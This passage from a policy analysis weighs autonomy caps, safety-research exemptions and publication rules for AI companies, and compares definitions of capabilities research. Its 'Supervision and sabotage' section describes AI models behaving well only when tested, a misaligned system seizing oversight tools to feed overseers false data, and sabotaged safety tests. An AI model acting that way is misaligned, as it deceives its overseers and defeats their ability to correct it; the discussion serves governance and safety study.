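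This reply largely answers the argument, but it limits what the exemption can achieve. Scher and colleagues describe a dilemma: the first AI systems to match people's general abilities may not quickly solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, while more capable systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create. An exemption for existing models avoids that danger but forgoes the help of more capable systems. It is still useful if existing models can do much of the needed safety work, such as testing and monitoring.

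A fixed list of models does not completely fix their abilities either. Scher and colleagues warn that someone could find a way to prompt an old model that makes it perform much better. A safety team would have good reason to look for such methods, which could work equally well for capabilities research. A regulator would therefore need to retest the listed models periodically, using the same tools and instructions that companies use with them.

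### Supervision and sabotage

If a cap is meant to keep people in control of AI agents, calling a project safety research is no reason to supervise it less. Lermen's calculation of how much agents can write applies to safety research as well as other AI research. He imagines 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or around a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. The agents would therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing power, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

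Safety programmes may be much smaller than this, but on the same figures a single agent running all day would write about as much as all 1,000 people could read. A supervisor does not need to read all of an agent's reasoning, just as a laboratory head does not need to hear every thought of a junior researcher. Oversight depends on whether people can rely on samples and summaries.

Lermen doubts that people can oversee automated alignment research by reading summaries. Other AI systems would have to write the summaries, and building AI that people can trust to report problems honestly is one of the goals of alignment research. The research would therefore depend on a solution it had not yet found. He also expects people to stop checking carefully after the first few summaries prove accurate. Agents may adopt more efficient ways of reasoning that people cannot read.

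Tests may not reveal the problem, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1% of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be in a test, but measurements of its internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29%.

Lermen also sketches how a disaster might begin, with a misaligned system taking over the tools people use to supervise it and feeding them false data. Capabilities then seem to be growing more slowly than they are, and alignment seems to be improving faster. His scenario suggests why sabotage could do the most harm in safety research, though he does not say this himself. If an agent sabotages a capabilities project, the resulting model performs badly and the company has a commercial reason to investigate, whereas a sabotaged safety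 test makes the model appear safe, and the company may give it more freedom. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even agents with no intention to deceive could produce dangerously misleading safety assessments.

Lermen's scenario is the best reason to doubt a full exemption, but it does not show that a uniform cap would be safer. Under a uniform cap of 30%, agents could still do 30% of the research without close direction, and a company could include its most sensitive safety tests in that share. A narrower exemption could let agents run many routine experiments while people designed the important tests and interpreted the results. That would protect against Lermen's scenario better than a uniform cap.

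If capabilities research is easier to automate than safety research, as Lermen claims, an exemption might speed up safety research less than its supporters hope. But a company under a uniform cap would also have one more reason to use its allowance on capabilities research, which favors an exemption. Lermen does not propose a cap, so he takes no side on the exemption.

### Agents and chips on standby

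A large automated safety programme needs chips, capable agents and software for running thousands of experiments. If the cap collapsed, a company could switch all of these to capabilities research almost overnight. Tom Davidson raises a similar worry, though not about safety exemptions, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). He criticises the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold back AI software from about 2030 while the world keeps building more computing power.

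In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than one without the agreement, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a year of progress would take less than a day. The scenario also lets companies research and publish algorithms that they are banned from using, so a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once.

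Davidson's largest figures are hard to believe. A reader's reply to the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps take a fixed amount of time, so more chips will not make a week-long experiment finish in an hour. But even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments less time to respond, and more companies and countries would have enough computing power to start an explosion of their own.

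The scenario already addresses this problem by letting each country destroy the other's computing power if it cheats. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to run. China would put its data centres in Canada, where the United States would have the same powers over them.

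Davidson doubts that this threat would work. A country might detect cheating too late, or fail to destroy the data centres before the cheating country had copied its models elsewhere. He worries most that the country would choose not to act, because it would lose its own data centres too if it carried out the threat. He would prefer to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. That would leave less spare computing power, but he concedes that it might require models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. He remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

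The AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), proposes studying a version of the plan that limits computing power more than algorithms. It notes that this version would also be easier to enforce. The post estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If each tenfold increase in computing sped up the explosion by the same factor throughout the period, a collapse in 2040 would make it anywhere from 150 to about 4,000 times faster, so Davidson's figure of 600 is only a rough guide.

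The objection is weaker when applied to a safety exemption, because companies would have most of the chips anyway. Suppose a company uses 70% of its computing power for customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capabilities research. If the cap collapsed, it could move the safety computing to capabilities research and have six times as much there. If it also cut off its customers, it would have 20 times as much. Without a safety programme, the company might use 95% of its computing for customers, and it could still increase capabilities computing 20-fold by cutting them off. The safety programme only makes the first part of the switch easier, because the company would lose no revenue and its research agents would already be running.

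The AI Futures Project thinks idle computing power is a smaller problem for short-lived limits within the United States than for an international agreement lasting decades. In either case, limiting the total number of chips would address the danger more directly than refusing to exempt safety research.

### What Article VIII restricts

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is one of the strictest detailed plans for halting AI progress, and MIRI was still promoting it in May in its *Summary* (2026). Its treatment of safety research is more complicated than simply allowing no exemption.

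A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetical operations, a little below the scale of leading models in mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Because better algorithms could make up for these limits, Article VIII also restricts some research. It covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make it harder to check that countries are obeying the agreement. Four kinds of research are on its list:

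- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or greatly reduce the computing needed to get there;
- methods of spreading training across many places so that it could escape inspection, or of evading the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist prohibited research. The body could change the boundary as AI developed, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

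Article VIII does not mention safety or alignment research, so it neither bans nor exempts such work as a category. It restricts research based on what the research would do. A study of how an existing model represents falsehoods would normally be allowed. An alignment method that also made general-purpose training much more efficient could be restricted, whatever its inventors intended. Article VIII also does not distinguish between research by people and research by AI agents, so as written it would let agents do alignment research with existing models if the work did not fall into a restricted category.

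Other parts of the proposal are more favourable to safety research. Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, even for runs above 10^24 operations if it supervises them. An appendix describes one way the agreement might develop, including a stage in which the world focuses on problems such as alignment. However, a safety team that invented a new training method could not try it in a run above 10^22 operations until the technical body had added it to the approved list.

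Scher and colleagues are nevertheless sceptical of automated alignment research. They say it might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful than they are today, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". They think early systems might be neither aligned nor controllable, and that it would be hard to be confident of either. Their argument is against ending the halt early in the hope that agents will solve alignment, and it does not rule out using agents for safety research during the halt.

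The agreement also shows that even a very strict regime has to classify some research. It would use interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, whistleblowers, and auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Refusing a safety exemption would spare a regulator this work only if the rule were as blunt as the customers-only pause.

### The price of a uniform rule

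Refusing any exemption means giving up the extra safety research, and possibly the testing, that agents could do while a cap held capabilities back. Opponents of an exemption mainly answer that much automated alignment research would be worth little, and that they would rather give people more time.

In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI says he expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but that people would be unlikely to accept this and stop. He therefore prefers a complete shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to choose one.

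The second answer is that a long enough halt would make up for losing the agents. Scher and colleagues want to delay superintelligence for as long as alignment requires, possibly decades. They think a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

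How convincing this argument is depends on how long the halt lasts. In the earlier example, a company made ten units of safety progress a month, six from agents and four from people. If capabilities research stopped for a year, the company would produce 120 units of safety progress with agents and 48 without them. People alone would need two and a half years to produce 120. That is a short time in a halt lasting decades, but probably longer than the United States could pause alone without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that China's nearest company would catch up in around six months, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year.

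A halt lasting decades would have to survive changes of government and growing commercial pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Plan A expresses sympathy for a complete shutdown but does not recommend it, on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to win support for. People doing safety research without the extra agents would also have decades to catch up only if capabilities research stopped or nearly stopped, and under a 30% cap it would continue.

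## The case for requiring publication instead of classifying research

A cap might still allow agents to do safety research if it exempted any automated research that the company published. The regulator would then check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding whether a project counts as safety research.

The AI Futures Project, the main advocate of this approach, credits alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring it. The group doubts that a regulator could classify research well, because companies know far more about their own experiments than any inspector does and because most projects will probably mix safety and capabilities.

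### Why publication might deter relabelling

Suppose a company spends $10 million on computing power to develop a training method that would win $30 million of business from rivals. It gains $20 million if it keeps the method secret, but loses $10 million if it has to publish at once, because its rivals adopt the method too and no business changes hands. A safety result keeps more of its value after publication, because a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and new restrictions on all of them.

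When a company publishes its research, other companies can benefit from it. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and as a commenter on *AI 2040* points out, OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

Publication also makes cheating easier to spot. Rivals have good reason to search the published work for useful methods, so they would soon notice if a company used its safety allocation for research on faster training.

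### The August design

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 version would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for published safety research, instead of exempting that research from a cap. In its full form, a company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits.

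The government would start with a much lower floor, around 5% of computing power, so that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. By default, companies would publish the results of everything they ran on it. They would also publish the code, apart from pre-approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture.

Researchers who wanted to withhold more would have to appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was published. This would reverse the usual treatment of trade secrets, since the auditors must not let a company hide findings that would help its competitors.

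The government would adjust these rules until the floor seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raise it to about 25%. It would track capabilities by testing companies' models, including unreleased ones, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But a company's score would also rise from its capabilities research elsewhere, especially while the floor was only 5%. To measure the published research's contribution, auditors would have to trace particular methods from the published experiments into new models. Some spillover would remain, and the group's forecasts assume it would be equivalent to using another 5% of computing power on capabilities.

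The group recommends a pilot with a floor of 5% to 20%, partly because the details of the publication rule, such as who controls redactions, need working out in practice. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the independent evaluator METR, describes what happened when companies controlled redactions for METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to misalignment. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. When METR could finally talk to more of its peers, they raised a series of points that the small group had missed.

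Auditors with the final say over redactions would avoid some of these problems, but only if companies could not deny them access. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post notes that companies could also withdraw from METR's exercise, whereas bank examiners have a legal right of access.

The AI Futures Project considers one alternative competitive with its own design. Companies would still have to meet a safety compute floor, but they could keep the research private. Auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain by building any capabilities insights into its most advanced models. The government would then adjust the floor based on that estimate.

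This design keeps dangerous findings and trade secrets inside the company and lets safety teams work with the company's best methods. However, it brings back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid and adds a harder one, because an auditor would have to estimate the value of a method that the company might never have tried at full scale.

The group's proposals from November are closer to the rival design. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes then moving computing power away from capabilities research. In its example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share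 for other research rises from 4% to 11%. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

These proposals depend on classification, and a supplement to *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* suggests where to draw the line between capabilities research and other research. The people who wrote it had earlier made the best-known argument for avoiding that line. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish whatever they classify as safety research, which would give them a reason to classify it honestly.

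### Combining a floor with an exemption

An exemption allows automated safety research but does not require any. A safety compute floor requires some safety research but does not specify whether people or AI systems do it, so people might have to direct most of the required work if an autonomy cap also covered safety research.

A combined rule could require a company to use at least 25% of its computing power for published safety research and let AI agents do all of that research. Any other AI research would count toward the cap, whatever its purpose. In the earlier example with a 30% cap, a company gained 0.7 of an autonomous task for each capabilities task it relabelled as safety. It could still relabel tasks under the combined rule, but it would have to publish the results of each one, which would make them available to its rivals.

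The AI Futures Project suggests something similar for exempting safety research from its proposed minimum age for models used in AI research. The government could require companies to use a minimum amount of their computing power for published safety research and forbid them to do safety research with the rest. Any other AI research would then have to be capabilities research, which only the older models could do. Without the ban, a company could use its newest model for an unpublished project and call it safety work, and auditors would again have to decide whether it was.

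A complete ban on unpublished safety research seems harsher than necessary. The regulator could instead allow it under the same limits as capabilities research. A team that needed to investigate a security flaw in private could then do so with people or older models. Monitoring would still need its own exception, because monitors have to run wherever agents are working, including on unpublished projects.

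Adding a floor to the exemption also weakens the deterrent. In the example above, the $10 million is a real cost only if the company could have used the computing power for something else, such as serving customers. Under a floor, it has to use that computing power for published research anyway, so its only choice is between publishing a safety result and publishing a capabilities result. Even a small private benefit from the capabilities result could lead it to choose that one. With a floor, the regulator therefore depends more on outsiders noticing capabilities research in the published record, and it needs some penalty for companies they catch.

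Setting a floor early may have little downside, even though nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan compared rules that give safety research a constant share of computing power and found that committing to a share before the safety technology is known does little harm unless the research also advances capabilities. That exception is a good reason to begin at 5%, since the pilot would give some idea of how much safety research advances capabilities before much computing power was committed.

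### Research transparency in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A* takes publication much further. It proposes what it calls total research transparency, which would have companies reveal nearly all their AI research, including algorithms, code and documentation. The public could buy computing power in the research data centres and experiment on models still in training. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would stay inside the data centres, along with much of the training data. A limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make the weights harder to smuggle out.

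If everything is public, safety research doesn't need a separate category. The plan is meant partly to remove the incentive to race for better algorithms, but more to improve the quality of decisions. It would let outside experts examine companies' safety claims and make it harder for companies and governments to abuse their power, for example by training secret loyalties into a model. Planned Obsolescence adds that once people agreed a practice was dangerous, checking whether a company was using it would be almost trivial.

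The paper compares total transparency with three alternatives. For each regime that allows new training, it estimates what share of algorithmic progress would leak, and it describes these figures as very rough.

| Regime | What outsiders can see | New training runs | Estimated leak of algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, partly redacted | Yes | 47% |
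| Algorithmic security | Very little, since researchers and auditors must stay on site | Yes | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | No new research to see | No | Not applicable |

If nearly half of algorithmic progress would leak even when reports are redacted, full openness gives away less than it first seems to. Algorithmic security would protect much more, but it would bar researchers from leaving the site or communicating with anyone outside, and few companies or researchers would accept that.

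If a publication rule applied only in the United States, the AI Futures Project would limit it to safety research. Unlike an international agreement, a domestic rule would not open up Chinese research in return. The group adds that the choice depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

Regulators who require publication must still decide which research to forbid. A critical review of *AI 2040* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding this. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Regulators in the two countries disagree about the danger, and their presidents threaten each other and bargain until both agree to a ban. One of the plan's authors replies that even this would be a significant improvement on the present and that he would welcome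 a better procedure. A domestic exemption avoids the diplomatic problem because one government makes the rules, but that government would still have to decide what to do when a published project turned out to be capabilities research.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes a narrower alternative, in which companies would not have to share their research but would have to offer any model they use internally to researchers at rival companies. If Anthropic built an excellent coding model, Google DeepMind could use it too and combine it with its own scientific data, so Anthropic would gain less from automating its research. The government would not have to inspect individual experiments, but it would have to stop companies from giving rivals a weakened version or charging absurd prices. The essay concedes that lagging companies would probably speed up at first. It does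 not propose an exemption for safety research, but sharing models would also make it less rewarding to relabel capabilities research as safety research, because rivals could use any better model that resulted.

### What publication gives away

Some safety research is dangerous to publish. A paper on how to make a model ignore its safeguards also serves as instructions for attackers, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data. Under the August design, auditors could redact material like this because it doesn't advance capabilities.

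Redaction helps less when the dangerous finding is a capabilities advance. Suppose a safety team discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. The auditors must make sure the method is published, even though anyone with enough chips could then use it. A commenter on *AI 2040* worries that new techniques could make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, too dangerous. Another commenter points out that publication can't be undone, so a cautious government should prefer rules it can reverse.

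One commenter on *AI 2040* would instead restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has done with military radar since the Second World War. One of its authors replies that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, though he is open to them if there is political will. As a compromise, auditors could send the most dangerous capabilities findings only to the other companies under the cap. The company that made the discovery would still lose its advantage over its main competitors, and the method would be less likely to reach everyone else. This would work best with a few well-secured companies, since any recipient could leak the finding.

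Foreign rivals could read the published work too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months and thinks much of China's progress already comes from copying American models and algorithms. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If so, publishing some methods would hurt the United States less than the lead in months suggests, because China would have fewer chips to use them on. More efficient methods would still let China do more with the chips it has.

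A secret project could also wait for published research and then carry out only the final training run. Romeo Dean describes this danger in an episode on Plan A of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. He guesses that algorithms may now become about ten times more efficient each year. After five years at that pace, a project with 0.1% of today's computing power could do as much as 100 times today's total could do with current algorithms. Dean and his co-author Thomas Larsen think inspectors could probably find about 99% of the relevant chips, but Dean says regulators would also have to keep algorithmic progress slow. A publication rule that covered only safety research would give a secret project less to copy, but it would lack the inspections that Plan A relies on.

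Publication might also make the safety research worse. The AI Futures Project recognises that companies may keep their best code and algorithms out of published experiments for fear of revealing them. Safety teams would then study older or simpler systems, and their results might not apply to the models that matter most. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models shows that this risk is real, because a successful method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

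The pre-approved exceptions and appeals to auditors are meant to reduce this problem. But every redaction gives a company somewhere to hide a useful capabilities result, so auditors who allow too many would weaken the deterrent. Companies might also avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often their models misbehave. Donating computing power to outside nonprofits would help get this research done, as long as the nonprofits could choose what to study and had access to the newest models.

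### Whether a company would still gain

The deterrent assumes that rivals benefit from a discovery as much as the company that made it. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that this neglects the advantage of being first. The company can start using a method before it publishes, and its staff already know how to make it work.

In the earlier example, the project cost $10 million and would bring in $30 million if it stayed secret. If the company can keep a fraction *f* of that $30 million despite publication, its profit in millions of dollars is 30*f* − 10, so it profits from relabelling if its head start preserves more than a third of the money. Under a floor, the company has to spend the computing power on published research anyway, so any *f* above zero makes capabilities research attractive unless the company has its own reasons to prefer safety research.

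The regulator could reduce *f* by requiring prompt publication. It could also forbid companies to use a result in their own models until rivals have had it for, say, three months. To enforce the wait, auditors would need to know only when the company published the result and when it began using it.

Another commenter on *AI 2040* suggests that companies would favour discoveries that rivals can't exploit because they work only with the company's own data or hardware. A third commenter imagines a company whose paper on training data is too vague to reproduce, while regulators take months to respond and competitors start copying what they can. Requiring code as well as results makes vague papers less of a problem, but it doesn't help if the code is useless without the company's private data.

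Publication could speed up capabilities research. The host of *Buying Into the Singularity* argues that talented researchers enjoy making discoveries and getting public credit for them. He recalls that DeepMind and OpenAI published much of their early work, and he thinks they had to allow this to attract such people. Dean finds the argument plausible and agrees that any slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulation.

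The industry's history supports him up to a point. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recounts that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Publishing did not stop either company from doing capabilities research. But much less money depended on the results then, and companies became more secretive as their methods grew more valuable, which suggests that they now expect to lose a good deal by publishing.

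One Plan A author replies on *AI 2040* that the weaker incentives for algorithmic research are intended, and that solving alignment probably requires some algorithmic progress. Under a safety exemption, a publication requirement can therefore make it less profitable to relabel capabilities research as safety work, but it cannot replace the cap on capabilities research. The requirement is also likely to deter a market leader more than a lagging company, because the leader gives away an advantage each time it publishes, while the lagging company has less to lose and may welcome any discovery that helps the whole field catch up.

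## Whether a rule can separate safety research from capabilities research

A regulator that requires publication still has to define capabilities research, because the cap on that research stays in place. Lifland argues that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research, short of switching off the chips, depends on knowing how companies use their computing power. Even a waiting period requires this knowledge. An auditor has to know which jobs are internal, which models they run, and whether a model already sold to customers is doing AI research whose results return to the company. A safety exemption adds the harder task of deciding which research counts as safety research.

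### Purpose, method, result and expected effect

A rule could classify research by its purpose, its method, its result, or its expected effect on capabilities. The same project can count as safety research under one of these criteria and capabilities research under another. Suppose a safety team trains a model to notice its own mistakes in long calculations, so that people can rely on its answers. The purpose is safety, but companies also use the same method, rewarding a large model for correct work, to make models better at mathematics. If the project succeeds, the model will be both more trustworthy and more capable. People may disagree about whether the gain in capability was expected, so the regulator's answer would depend on whom it asked.

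To apply a purpose test, an inspector would read the project proposal, the team's goals and the instructions it gave its agents, and might interview the staff. Anthropic's two-week wait uses such a test, since it covers research *aimed* at improving capabilities. A purpose test is easy to apply and draws on what researchers know about their own work. But a researcher can sincerely pursue safety and still find a faster way to train models, and the company gains as much as if the researcher had been looking for it.

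Purpose is also harder to identify when agents do the work. A person might ask an agent to improve a safety monitor, and the agent might decide to rewrite the training code first and start a dozen other agents to help. The logs that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep would record which agent started each research job and which jobs and agents that job started in turn, so an inspector could see where the work departed from its original aim. The rule would still have to specify whether the person's instruction or the agent's later decision determines the purpose.

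Under a method test, the inspector would look at the code, the data, the size of the run and whether the run changed the model. Companies can log most of this automatically, and two inspectors would usually agree on it. A rule might exempt experiments that only read a finished model's internal activity and count every run that trains a model toward the cap. IFP's idea of specifying risky research activities in advance could take this form.

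Safety and capabilities researchers share most of their methods, which makes it hard for a rule to separate the two by method. Fine-tuning a model on AI research tasks may be a test for hidden abilities or the first step towards a better research agent. Reading a model's internal activity may reveal deception or show which parts of the network a company could remove to save computing power. A list of methods also goes out of date as researchers invent new ones, so the regulator has to decide whether new methods start out exempt or restricted.

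A result test comes closest to the purpose of a cap. The inspector would compare models before and after a project, or measure how much less computing power the company now needs to reach the same score. Gan defines the two kinds of research by what they produce: capability research advances the frontier, while safety research builds knowledge that lowers later risk. This definition works in an economic model, where the modeller decides what each unit of computing power achieves. A regulator has to wait for the results, and by then the company already has any faster training method it found. A result test also misses failed research. If a company runs 100 speculative training experiments and five succeed, the test counts only those five, although the company had to run all 100 to find them.

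Results are more useful for correcting earlier decisions about exemptions. If an exempt project used 2% of a company's computing power and turned out to speed up training, the regulator could take two percentage points off the company's next allowance for capabilities research. This would give the company a reason to be careful about what it called safety research. The penalty would work only if an auditor could trace the gain to one project, but new models usually combine the results of many projects.

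Under an expected-effect test, specialists would read a research plan before the work begins and estimate how much it would advance capabilities. Article VIII of the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose works roughly like this. Judging research by its likely consequences also has a precedent in physics. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, held back results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement was ordinary physics in purpose and method, but it showed that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

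Those physicists were judging work in their own field, and they wanted to keep the secret. An AI regulator would know less than the company it regulates, and the company would have a commercial reason to play down the likely gain. Small differences of opinion could also reverse a decision, because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance in research that no one has tried. Suppose a rule restricts any project with an expected gain in training efficiency above 5%. A project with a 1% chance of a tenfold improvement has an expected gain of 9%, so the rule restricts it. If another specialist puts the chance at 0.1%, the expected gain is 0.9% and the project is exempt.

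### Westover and Sheffield's definition

A workable rule will probably have to combine these tests, using features an inspector can see as proxies for effects that nobody can measure in time. Westover and Sheffield take roughly this approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (17 November 2026). They want a standard definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI.

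They set three requirements:

- Sharply limiting the computing power spent on capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- This should remain true even if companies change or reframe their work to avoid the label.
- The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how it classifies an activity, even when they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

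Unlike an expected-effect test, the last requirement separates agreement about what a project involves from agreement about its likely effects. Two experts may argue for weeks about whether a project will lead to better models but agree immediately that it involves training a large model on programming problems. Before adopting the definition, a government could check whether it meets this requirement by giving several experts the same 100 project descriptions and counting how often their verdicts match.

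Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that a rule counting all of an AI company's work as capabilities activities would meet all three requirements, and they consider it the simplest option. But they exclude some kinds of work from the total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They accept the extra complexity because companies could use their remaining computing power to improve safety, and because outside access to AI models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

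On a natural reading, the word "narrow" limits the exclusion to work that is useful for safety and not much else. It would cover testing whether a model lies to its users, but not teaching a model to reason more carefully about everything. An exemption based on purpose would also cover the second project if the team hoped to make the model more honest.

Westover and Sheffield would also give up the safety exemption early to keep their rule workable. If the definition proves hard to apply, they suggest dropping narrow safety activities, narrow product development or both from the list of exclusions. If safety activities were dropped, safety research would count towards the same limit as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would similarly give up the exceptions to its age limit.

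They would much rather the definition mistakenly count harmless work as capabilities research than mistakenly exempt work that speeds up AI from the limit. They don't claim that it measures whether an activity will really improve capabilities, since they think the boundary is too fuzzy for that.

The strength of this preference affects which projects the cap should cover. Suppose a project has probability *p* of substantially advancing capabilities, wrongly exempting it would do *a* units of harm, and wrongly restricting it would do *b* units. The regulator should then restrict it whenever *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong exemption is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, so even a project with an 11% chance of substantially advancing capabilities should be restricted. Westover and Sheffield give no ratio,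 so a legislature would have to choose one, at least implicitly.

Someone who supports an exemption because safety research is urgent would choose a smaller ratio than someone who mainly wants to slow AI down. Restricting a safety project also does more than delay it, because a project that counts as capabilities research has to compete with real capabilities research for the company's limited allowance. Suppose a company may spend 20% of its computing power on capabilities research, and the rule wrongly includes safety projects that use 5%. The company can keep those projects and have 15% left for capabilities, or drop them and use the whole 20%. The regulator has left that choice to the company, which may well drop the safety projects.

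Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how the definition classifies work that uses hardly any computing power. This makes sense for a cap on computing power but not for a cap on the share of tasks that agents do autonomously. A thousand small evaluation tasks may use very little computing power and still considerably loosen a badly drafted cap on the share of tasks. A regulator that used the definition for a task-based cap would need to add rules for tasks that use little computing power.

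### Dean and Larsen's definition

Dean and Larsen published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on the same day. Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on their drafts, so the two definitions are not independent, though they differ in emphasis. Dean and Larsen count computing power as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also helps safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable AI, and running models internally to support any of these. Supplement C of the proposal covers the boundary in more detail.

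Dual-use safety research therefore falls on the capabilities side. It is less clear how useful research has to be for capabilities before it counts as dual-use, because the wording changes between categories. Non-capabilities research must have "minimal" effects on capabilities outside its own aim, while the internal use of models counts as safety if it has no "significant" effects of that kind. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use their non-capabilities computing for work that greatly advances capabilities.

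The wording could matter in court, though. Suppose an interpretability project lets a company train its models 0.1% faster. The project counts as capabilities research if that means research with "any positive capabilities effects", but the effect is also "minimal", so the project fits the description of non-capabilities research too. Applied literally, the first wording would exempt very little safety research, because a better understanding of a model can nearly always help someone improve it. "Minimal" is probably the better guide to what Dean and Larsen intend, because their example of pacing increases the share of computing power for non-capabilities research, which would make no sense if the category were almost empty.

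Under their proposal, AI systems and people would work together to sort the logged jobs. The company would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but weighted toward those that use more computing power. Reports every two weeks would give the public up to 780 descriptions a year from each company. Outsiders could compare how two companies had classified similar work, and a regulator could turn the clearest examples into guidance.

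### The same cases under both definitions

In the table below, "exempt" means the work does not count toward the capabilities total. "Stated" marks a verdict that Dean and Larsen give directly. The other verdicts come from applying a definition's general wording to the case, and the people who wrote the definition might rule differently.

| Case | Westover and Sheffield | Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
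| Interpretability that only reads a finished model | Exempt | Exempt if minimal effects are allowed, otherwise capabilities |
| Training a model to follow human preferences | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Methods for supervising stronger models | Probably capabilities | Capabilities |
| Running dangerous-capability tests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Training a large, deliberately misaligned test model | Probably capabilities | Exempt |
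| Running monitors that check for misuse | Exempt | Separate category, outside research (stated) |
| Building an automated safety researcher | Capabilities | Capabilities |

The clearest disagreement is over deliberately misaligned test models, which researchers train to pursue a hidden goal so they can see whether their methods detect it. The finished model is no more capable than an ordinary one, so Dean and Larsen's definition, which depends on effects, should exclude this work. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that companies can't escape by describing their work differently, and they would rather count too much than too little. This suggests they would include a large training run of this kind, because it looks much the same to an inspector whether or not the model will have a hidden goal, and the company might learn something from it about training its next model. They would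 not much mind how the rule classified a short fine-tuning run, because it would use so little computing power.

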